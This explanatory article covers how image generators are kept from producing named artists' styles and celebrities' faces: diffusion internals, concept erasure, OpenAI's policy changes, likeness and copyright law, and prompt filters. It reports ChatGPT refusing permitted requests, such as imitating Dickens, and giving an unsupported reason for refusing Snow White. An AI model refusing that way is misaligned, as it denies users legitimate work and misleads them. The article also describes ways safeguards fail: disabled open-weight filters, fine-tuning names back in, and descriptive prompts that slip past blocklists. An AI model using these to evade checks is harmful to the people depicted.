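# Stopping Image Models from Producing Named Artists and Celebrities: Refusals, Training-Data Exclusion and Concept Erasure

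## How a name in a prompt becomes a face or a style

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, including the work of living artists and photographs of celebrities. A user can therefore often type an artist's name and get a new picture in that artist's style, or type an actor's name and get a convincing fake photograph of the actor doing something they never did. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

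Developers who want to stop a model from producing a named person's face or an artist's style can refuse the request or withhold the picture, leave the material out of the training data, or edit the trained model so that the name no longer produces that face or style. Researchers call this last approach concept erasure, and they disagree about whether it removes anything from the model. Each approach acts on a different part of the system, which we can see by following the prompt "a harbour in the style of [artist]" from start to finish.

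*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, the type of system described here. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, from the company Stability AI. Most erasure research uses it because anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does.

### From noise to a harbour

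A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the picture. Two separate networks handle the resizing, with an encoder that shrinks pictures during training and a decoder that expands the finished result. According to the model card on Microsoft Azure, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2 shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 × 512 colour picture thus becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 grid, called the latent, which has 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

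A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a list of numbers for each. The encoder is usually part of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. We call the encoder's whole output $c$.

The two routes meet in the network that removes the noise. At several depths this network contains cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the image:

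$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's internal description of it, with one row for each position in the picture. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices that produce a query for each position ($Q$) and a key and a value for each token ($K$ and $V$). Multiplying queries by keys scores each position against each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A patch where water is forming might draw mostly on "harbour", while the artist's name can contribute everywhere, since a style affects the whole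 picture.

Keys and values in the cross-attention layers depend only on the text, so these layers are an obvious place to block a name's effect. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls them "a gateway to the prompt". The paper also compares two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, in which positions in the picture exchange information, contributed car features either way. So at least some of what the network has learned about how a thing looks is outside the cross-attention layers.

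All of this comes from a simple training exercise. A program takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent $z$, mixes in random noise, and has the network predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\;\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, $t$ is a randomly chosen step that sets how much noise is added, and $z_t$ is the latent after the noise is mixed in. The network's prediction, given the noisy latent, the encoded caption and the step, is $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The squared double bars sum the squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

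Names affect training because they help with the prediction, even though the formula has no term for artists or faces. If noise half hides a painting and the caption names the painter, a network that connects the name with the painter's short, swirling strokes will make a smaller error than one that doesn't. Over many examples, training ties the name to whatever the pictures captioned with it have in common.

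To make the harbour, the sampling program starts with a latent of pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues give a range of 25 to 1,000 steps. The decoder then expands the final latent into a picture in one pass.

One more ingredient matters a good deal for names. A network that simply follows its training tends to follow the prompt rather loosely, and classifier-free guidance corrects this by exaggerating the prompt's effect:

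$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\bigr]$$

The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$, and one without it, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$. The bracket is the difference between them, and $\alpha$, the guidance scale, multiplies it. At $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it goes further in the same direction. The sampler uses the result, $\tilde\epsilon$, in place of the plain prediction. Ho and Salimans, who invented the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), write the formula as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, which is equivalent, with $\alpha=1+w$. To train the network to make the second prediction, they dropped the condition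 (for a text model, the caption) from a random share of the training examples. They found that more guidance improved individual images but reduced variety. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted the method.

When a prompt contains an artist's name, guidance amplifies the difference the name makes. Several suppression methods reverse the sign of the same bracketed term, which pushes the picture away from a concept.

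### Names, captions and likeness

Web captions are a poor guide to what a picture shows. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) searched for the names of artists and well-known people in the captions of LAION, the public collection of web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. On average, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions included a name contained the person or style. Some captions naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise, belong to pictures she isn't in. A model still learns to link a name to a face or style if there are enough pictures, which they estimate to be a few hundred.

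Whether a name works in a prompt also depends on the text encoder. When Stable Diffusion 2 came out in November 2022, users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts for the first version, no longer gave the expected result. Many assumed that Stability AI had deleted his work, but the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied it, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. The new version had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a text encoder trained on LAION data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's undisclosed training data "had loads of celebrities and artists", while LAION's did not. By his account, Rutkowski's paintings were still in the image model's training set, but the new encoder didn't give the model a useful signal for his name.

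*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) confirmed by measurement that version 1.4 captured Rutkowski's style and version 2.1 did not. The paper cites a report that the developers had excluded his work from the training data, which contradicts Mostaque. The generated images can't settle the disagreement, because the style would be lost whether his work was missing from the data or the model didn't recognise his name.

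None of this requires the model to reproduce an existing picture. Verma and colleagues distinguish memorisation, the replication of a specific training image, from imitation, the production of a recognisable person or style in response to varied prompts. Somepalli and colleagues' working definition of style is the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective.

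Image models do copy pictures from their training data, but rarely. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. They targeted heavily duplicated pictures because models are far more likely to copy them. A strict test of pixel distance found 94 near-copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

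The same researchers also asked the model for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result was clearly Obama but did not copy any training picture. The four nearest training pictures were all more than twice as far from it as the cutoff for a copy. Removing duplicates from the training data would therefore help with the 109 copies but do very little to prevent new pictures of Obama, because the model's version of his face comes from what many photographs share and there is no single entry to delete.

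### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can intervene at four points in handling the harbour prompt, and publishing the model's weights affects each one differently. In a hosted service, users reach the model only through the developer's servers, so the developer controls every step. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or change them on their own computer.

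| Place | What the developer does | After the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Leaves out the artist's works or the person's pictures | Stays in effect until someone trains the name back in |
| Weights | Edits the trained model | Stays in effect, with the same weakness |
| Generation | Steers each denoising step away from the concept | Optional: the user runs the steps |
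| Checks around the model | Refuse or rewrite prompts, withhold finished images | Optional: the user can delete them |

The last row has a well-known precedent. The first Stable Diffusion included a filter for explicit images, but users could easily switch it off because the code was public. For the second version, Stability AI filtered the training data and trained again, which Gandikota and colleagues estimate took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). On a set of 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate content, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. That is a lot of computation to remove about half of the flagged images, and nudity is arguably easier to find in a dataset than an artist's influence.

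Gandikota and colleagues propose editing the weights as an alternative that takes less computation, and argue that a user with access to the weights can't get around it. This is a fair comparison with filters, which such a user can turn off, but the edit may not be permanent because the user can train the model further.

Such further training, usually on little data, is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's own weights. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 4 requires training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is small and easy to share. *DiffSim* (2024) describes LoRA as able to generate new pictures consistent with a few training images in a given style. In 2022, Mostaque told users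 that removing content from a trained model is hard and adding it is much easier, and that anyone who missed the artists and celebrities could fine-tune them back in.

### What people mean by "unlearning"

Writers on this subject use one word for three different results. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this confusion leads policymakers to expect things that no method delivers.

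A developer can leave the material out of the training data from the start, or discard the model and train a new one without it. The excluded pictures then can't have affected the weights, but the model may still produce images like them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something very like him, because the licensed pictures include people's own holiday photographs from places such as Disney World.

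Machine unlearning in the strict sense aims to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been used, without retraining it from scratch. Some of these methods come with proofs that the changed model is close to a retrained one. But nearly all of them were built for classifiers, and those with the strongest guarantees need a special training procedure from the start, so a developer can't apply them to an existing image generator.

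Concept erasure has a different target. It aims to stop a model from producing a chosen style, person or object, whichever training images taught it. Gandikota and colleagues explain why the strict version doesn't fit: an artist's style may come from "a large and unknown subset of the training data", so nobody can list the pictures to unlearn. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the goal as a condition on output: the images that follow from a prompt naming the concept should not be typical images of it. A model can meet that condition while its weights still encode the style. Bogen and colleagues therefore class such edits with output filters, as suppression, and doubt that either deserves the name of unlearning. (A filter that blocks Spider-Man must itself have learned what Spider-Man looks like, so the system as a whole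 has forgotten nothing.)

The literature does not consistently distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) has a section on the difference, but its opening illustration labels the erased model "the unlearned model".

### Measuring whether the name still works

The CLIP score is one of three numbers that erasure studies mostly report. It measures how well an image matches a text by comparing CLIP's encodings of the two. After a successful erasure, the score should fall for prompts with the erased name and hold steady for others. It can miss style, because a picture of a harbour matches most of a prompt for a harbour by a named artist, whatever style it is in. Somepalli and colleagues tested CLIP's image encodings on 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. The nearest match to a given work was by the same artist 59.4% of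 the time, against 64.6% for a model they had trained to recognise style.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the average and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A small distance between a model's pictures before and after an edit suggests that the edit did little general damage. Because FID summarises thousands of pictures, it can stay low even when the model can no longer imitate an artist whose style is similar to the one the edit targeted.

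Classifier accuracy is the share of generated images in which a separate recognition network identifies the artist, person or object. Lower accuracy is better for an erased concept, but accuracy also falls when the image is ruined or when it keeps a resemblance that a human viewer would notice but the classifier was not trained to detect.

All three depend on which prompts the researchers try. A model may fail to imitate an artist when prompted with the artist's name but succeed when prompted with a description of the artist's paintings. Bogen and colleagues stress that testing a model's outputs doesn't reveal what its parameters hold.

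### Generators that work differently

Some image generators don't follow the path described above. OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025. The accompanying safety document contrasts it with the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, and describes it as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, as language models do with text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) adds that a single network processes text, sound and images. The newsletter Interconnects reports an outside guess that a diffusion model finishes the picture after an autoregressive first pass.

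Filters on the prompt and the finished image work the same way for diffusion and autoregressive models. Most erasure methods are harder to apply to purely autoregressive models, because they change how a network predicts noise or how its cross-attention layers process the prompt, and a purely autoregressive model doesn't predict noise.

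## Which people and styles are protected, and on what legal ground

A developer must first decide which names to refuse, exclude or erase. OpenAI has publicly explained its choices since 2023 and has changed them over that time. Some of those choices follow the law, while others go well beyond it.

### OpenAI's rules, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it would refuse any request for an image "in the style of a living artist" and use a blocklist of living artists' names. It also tried to block all images of public figures, citing misinformation and "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation". It cited only "questions and concerns within the creative community" for the artist restrictions, and did not claim that the law required the refusal.

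OpenAI began treating artists and public figures differently in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) repeats the artist refusal almost word for word but drops the block on public figures. ChatGPT would now depict adult public figures by name, as long as the picture didn't break rules on content such as violence, hate and erotica. It still wouldn't produce photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. Anyone could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI justified the change by citing the educational, historical, satirical and political uses it would allow.

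The rule for editing was stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) links to an opt-out form for public figures, but forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user could therefore generate a new picture of a senator without permission, but needed the senator's consent to edit a photograph. The distinction makes more sense for private people, because a model usually can't draw a stranger from a name alone, while anyone can upload the stranger's photograph. For public figures it looks inconsistent, since a generated picture can be as convincing as an edited one.

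OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from November 20, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Both conditions must hold, so the rule allows an obvious cartoon of a president made without consent but not a fake photograph that people could take for real. The policies also forbid impersonation and attempts to infringe intellectual property, but they don't specifically address artists' styles.

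OpenAI's safety documents for its latest image generators, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), both treat convincing deepfakes of real people as violations. Neither mentions artists' styles or the opt-out for public figures, and neither withdraws the 2025 rules. Outsiders can only find out whether the current generator still refuses living artists' styles by testing it.

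### Living or dead, artist or studio

Copyright doesn't justify protecting only living artists, because in the European Union, and for most newer works in the United States, it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Picasso died in 1973, so his paintings stay in copyright in France until the end of 2043. Lost income is a better reason for the distinction, since only a living illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator, although a dead artist's heirs may lose licence fees. OpenAI's own example doesn't fit a living-artists rule very well, because the DALL·E 3 system card illustrates its policy on artists' styles by pairing a prompt for "a Picasso-inspired cat" with the same prompt without the painter's name.

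In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed which authors' writing styles ChatGPT would imitate. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots, published on July 15 by the research outlet No Latency, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By July 27, ChatGPT was also refusing requests from the news site Ars Technica to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. *Copyright win?* (Hajdari, 2026) also reports that ChatGPT refuses to imitate authors who have been dead for decades.

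ChatGPT told another news site that Agatha Christie's works were still in copyright, and The Next Web concludes that the restriction now covers "anyone still in copyright". Dickens doesn't fit that rule, because he died in 1870 and his novels are out of copyright. Either the rule is broader than copyright or ChatGPT applies it loosely.

Within days of the GPT-4o launch, people were publicly arguing about the difference between an artist and a studio. Users had turned photographs and old memes into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI largely encouraged them, according to Fortune (2025), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. OpenAI said it still blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work, as reported in The Decoder's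 *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests anyway, citing copyright.

Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, treated OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists' styles as the end of the trend, but noted that the 2023 card had contained the same wording. According to OpenAI's explanation, the refusal didn't cover the studio's name.

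The distinction is hard to defend in this case. Audiences associate Ghibli's look above all with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive and who said in 2016 that he "would never wish to incorporate this technology" into his work. Under OpenAI's rule, a user can get much the same picture by typing the studio's name instead of his. But a ban on studio styles would give one company control over a way of drawing that many employees and imitators share.

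Copyright can protect a character but not a style. A picture of Totoro, the large grey creature in the Ghibli film named after him, may therefore infringe copyright regardless of its style. Disney and Universal based their June 2025 lawsuit against the image company Midjourney on characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions.

### Opt-out or consent first

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the looser policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post published in the week of the GPT-4o launch. She argues that employees of AI labs shouldn't decide what other people may create. In her view, broad restrictions feel safe, but the people who set them are weighing small everyday benefits, such as a joke between friends, against hypothetical disasters, and nobody sees the good uses that a ban prevents. Blocking public figures also requires someone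 to judge who is "important enough" for protection, whereas an opt-out list lets people decide for themselves.

I don't think this last argument is enough to justify an opt-out. It supports treating everyone alike, which a developer could also do by requiring everyone's consent. The choice depends on who should bear the burden when a person has said nothing. Under an opt-out, people have to learn that the model can depict them and then find the form, and until they do, other users can make pictures of them.

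In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. About two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed a great many pictures of public figures. It suggested that politicians had either chosen not to opt out or didn't know they could.

Requiring consent first also has a serious drawback, because it lets the subject veto satire. Few ministers would license a caricature that mocks them. A rule against deception avoids this problem because it covers only pictures that viewers could mistake for real ones. It works less well when pictures are reposted, since a fake photograph that everyone in one forum recognises as a joke may look like news elsewhere without its caption.

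The Decoder suspects that competition and politics also influenced OpenAI's decision. Elon Musk's xAI was then offering a generator with almost no restrictions, and American technology companies were under pressure to moderate less.

OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025. After complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and others, it strengthened protections for living people but continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review. Users responded by making many videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice A. King objected to how users portrayed him.

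OpenAI maintained that there are "strong free speech interests" in showing dead public figures, but it let their estates ask for removal, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

By March 2026, Sora required users who uploaded pictures of people to attest that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. This declaration makes the user responsible but is weak evidence that those people consented. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, according to a notice on its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

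On July 8, 2026, after criticism of Meta's new image generator, Muse, the talent agency CAA, which represents actors and other performers, called on the company to protect people's likenesses better. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) quotes the agency's position that no third party should use anyone's name, image, likeness, voice or creative work "without clear, documented consent". Because it includes creative work, the demand covers training data as well as finished pictures. Read literally, it would also prohibit ordinary newspaper cartoons of real people who haven't consented. CAA has an interest in requiring consent because its clients earn money from licensing their likenesses, while Meta has an interest in not having to ask for it.

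### What other companies allow

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids impersonating an individual "living or dead" without disclosure and in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. The ban resembles OpenAI's authenticity rule but explicitly mentions the dead.

In its terms, Midjourney forbids users to try to violate other people's intellectual property and warns that it will recover its costs from those who do so knowingly. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy bars users from violating people's privacy or right of publicity and from depicting real people pornographically. In January 2026, after users had made xAI's chatbot Grok undress women in photographs, the social network X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in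 revealing clothing. None of these rules prohibits imitating a living artist's style in itself.

For text, the No Latency audit found equally little agreement. According to The Next Web, ChatGPT and Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats, and Google's Gemini complied without them.

Adobe's stock library has the strictest rule here. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars sellers of AI-generated pictures from using the names of artists, real known people or fictional characters in their prompts, titles or keywords. It also bans the phrases "in the style of" and "inspired by". Adobe can be this strict because it is choosing what to sell, and buyers of stock pictures want few legal risks.

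### Copyright and style

Copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and the TRIPS agreement, which binds the United States and the European Union, similarly protects expression but not ideas. Someone who paints a new harbour scene in a living artist's style therefore doesn't normally infringe that artist's copyright.

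The distinction between style and protected expression is less clear when a picture borrows details along with the style. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), the artist Saul Steinberg sued over a film poster that resembled his *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. The poster showed a different view, but its layout and lettering were similar and some of its buildings were nearly identical. The court found infringement and remarked that style is "one ingredient of 'expression'". A similar style can therefore be evidence that someone copied a work, although nobody owns the style itself.

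Most images generated "in the style of" an artist therefore don't themselves infringe copyright, though a few may come too close to a particular painting. Refusing every request that names the artist goes much further than copyright requires. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted by The Next Web, points out that nobody could previously imitate a creator's personal style "as well and as inexpensively" as AI can. That is a reason to reconsider the law, but it doesn't change what the law protects now.

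### Rights in a likeness

Many legal systems give people some control over how their face is used. In the United States, this control is called the right of publicity and comes from state law. California's statute covers knowingly using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. It exempts uses in news, public affairs and political campaigns. A separate section protects people for 70 years after death if their identity had commercial value.

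Leaving out a celebrity's name doesn't always avoid liability. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown next to a game board like the one on her show. The advertisement used neither her name nor her face. By the same reasoning, an advertiser who describes a celebrity to an image generator without naming them could be liable for the resulting image.

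In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court judged an artistic use of a likeness by asking whether the likeness was raw material for something new or "the very sum and substance" of the work. A realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, sold on T-shirts, failed this test. A satirical scene built around a politician is more likely to pass than a plain AI portrait of an actor on a mug.

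A few newer laws deal with AI directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends liability to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. It probably doesn't cover a general image generator, but it might cover an add-on trained to produce one singer's face. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas, with exceptions for news, satire and parody.

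Europe has no single right of publicity either. Since 1907, German law has required a person's consent to distribute or display their portrait, with exceptions for contemporary events. For ten years after the person's death, their relatives' consent is required instead. English law has no general right in one's image. Rihanna stopped a retailer from selling T-shirts with her photograph only because buyers might have thought she had endorsed them, a ruling the Court of Appeal upheld in 2015. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their face and voice.

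Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), recognisable pictures of living people are personal data, so a company needs a legal basis both to train on them and to generate new ones. The EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the pictures are artificial, but it doesn't require the subject's consent. The disclosure duty is lighter for evident satire and art.

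### Whether training infringes

Training an image model involves copying pictures, whatever the model later produces. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the originals. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on language models trained on books. Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that large numbers of competing AI works could defeat the defence in a case with better evidence.

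That warning matters for style because a generated picture that copies no particular painting can still take work away from the painter. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office argued that imitation of style may count as market harm when a court judges the training. Anyone would still be free to imitate a style, but a model's imitations could count against its developer's fair-use defence. Refusing requests for them could help the developer by reducing the harm. Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between its model and users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and the authors suing Anthropic didn't allege that any had. But filtering outputs is only one consideration in a defence of the training, and it can't undo the copying.

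The main American case about artists is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which three illustrators brought in January 2023. Greg Rutkowski, whose name stopped working in Stable Diffusion 2, later joined them. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their copyright claims proceed, including the claim that the model itself contains copies of their works. He found the allegations plausible but did not decide whether they were true. He also let false endorsement claims proceed against Midjourney, whose chief executive had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles its model could produce.

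The artists relied partly on a statement by Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true, because two gigabytes spread over about two billion training pictures leaves roughly one byte for each. But Carlini, Nasr and colleagues recovered near-copies of some training pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, so a claim about particular pictures could succeed even if a claim about the whole collection fails.

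### Whether the weights contain copies

Courts in London and Munich reached different answers to this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

Getty Images, a large picture library, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability AI had by then blocked the prompts in question. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

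Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its works. She held that an infringing copy could be intangible but had to have contained a copy at some point, and that the model's weights had never stored any of Getty's works. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because early versions had sometimes reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 it got permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies. It has since signed a deal, announced in June 2026, that licenses OpenAI to display its pictures.

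In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this counted as copying. EU law permits some copying for text and data mining, but the court read that exception as covering the analysis of works, not their permanent storage in a model. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

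Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence. Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion didn't store its pictures, while GEMA could show that the model produced the lyrics nearly word for word. Applied to image models, the Munich reasoning would cover a photograph that a model can reproduce. It would not obviously cover a style, because copyright doesn't protect style, even if a model's weights store it. A developer who accepts that reasoning therefore still has no legal reason under it to remove an artist's style from the weights.

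### Which duties a refusal can meet

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs from data mining, and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its copyright chapter asks them to:

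- write a copyright policy and keep it up to date;
- collect only material that they can lawfully access when they crawl the web;
- respect opt-outs that a machine can read;
- reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected training material in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact to whom rightsholders can complain.

Only the fourth item concerns outputs, and it covers copies of protected works, not styles or faces. OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act binds all four companies regardless of what they signed.

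| Legal question | What it concerns | What a refusal can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a generated picture copy a protected work? | Output | Prevent the infringement, if the refusal works |
| Does a picture misuse someone's likeness? | Output, and often how people use it | Prevent the picture, if the refusal works |
| Did the developer copy works unlawfully for training? | Training | Nothing directly, though it may support a fair-use defence |
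| Did the developer respect opt-outs and publish a summary? | Training | Nothing |
| Did the developer have a legal basis for using personal data? | Both | Help with outputs only |
| Do the weights contain a copy of a work? | The model itself | Nothing, if a court follows the Munich ruling |

In its London case against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about outputs after the company blocked the prompts, but it continued to argue that the model itself was unlawful.

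## How a hosted service blocks a request, and how often it fails

Stability AI's block satisfied Getty, but a block can satisfy a litigant and still let some pictures through. Much of the public evidence on how often blocks fail comes from OpenAI, which has published descriptions and tests of its policy filters since 2023. A policy filter is a check outside the image model that refuses or rewrites a request or withholds a finished image. A hosted service usually runs several, because the conversation, the prompt, an uploaded photograph and the finished picture can each reveal a problem that the others don't.

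### From the message to the picture

When a ChatGPT user requested an image in October 2023, the language model GPT-4 read the message and wrote a more detailed prompt for the image model DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's description of the system, GPT-4 was the first filter because it could decline to write that prompt.

A chat model can recognise what someone wants from the whole conversation, without needing a particular word, but the reasons it gives for refusing are less dependable. In MediaPost's *snow white and the seven prompts*, ChatGPT refused to draw Snow White and kept refusing after the user pointed out that Disney had just announced a $1 billion deal licensing its characters to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that even such a deal wouldn't let it make new artwork of those characters for third parties. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT had access to the contract, so the user couldn't tell whether the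 refusal was correct.

A blocklist is much simpler. A program compares the text with a list of forbidden names and refuses the request if it finds one. OpenAI kept lists in several categories, among them public figures and living artists. The check is fast and predictable, but it can't distinguish a painter from someone else with the same name, and it misses anyone not on the list.

A prompt classifier is a model trained to label text as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifiers on the messages between ChatGPT and the user, and refused the request if they flagged a violation. A classifier can catch wording that a blocklist misses, but it will also flag some harmless text.

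Rewriting the prompt gives the user a picture instead of a refusal. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the prompt asked for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and shorts and playing the ukulele. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a political leader" and kept the beach, clothes and ukulele. It also replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela with "a well-respected elderly black politician".

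The Mandela example suggests why rewriting the prompt isn't enough. The new wording removes his name but still describes him fairly well, and a model trained on thousands of photographs of Mandela may well produce his face. OpenAI presents all three examples under a note that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes generated public figures the prompt hadn't explicitly requested. A vaguer description would be safer but further from what the user wanted.

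Rewriting a prompt can also cause unintended changes to the image. OpenAI had ChatGPT add details to vague prompts, partly to make pictures of people more diverse. In one test, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. In another, human onlookers appeared in a scene about tiny potato kings. Having another language model rewrite the prompt a second time improved compliance with OpenAI's guidelines, raising the score on an internal scale from 64.0 to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 without this second round because of the extra delay and other trade-offs.

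### Checking pictures

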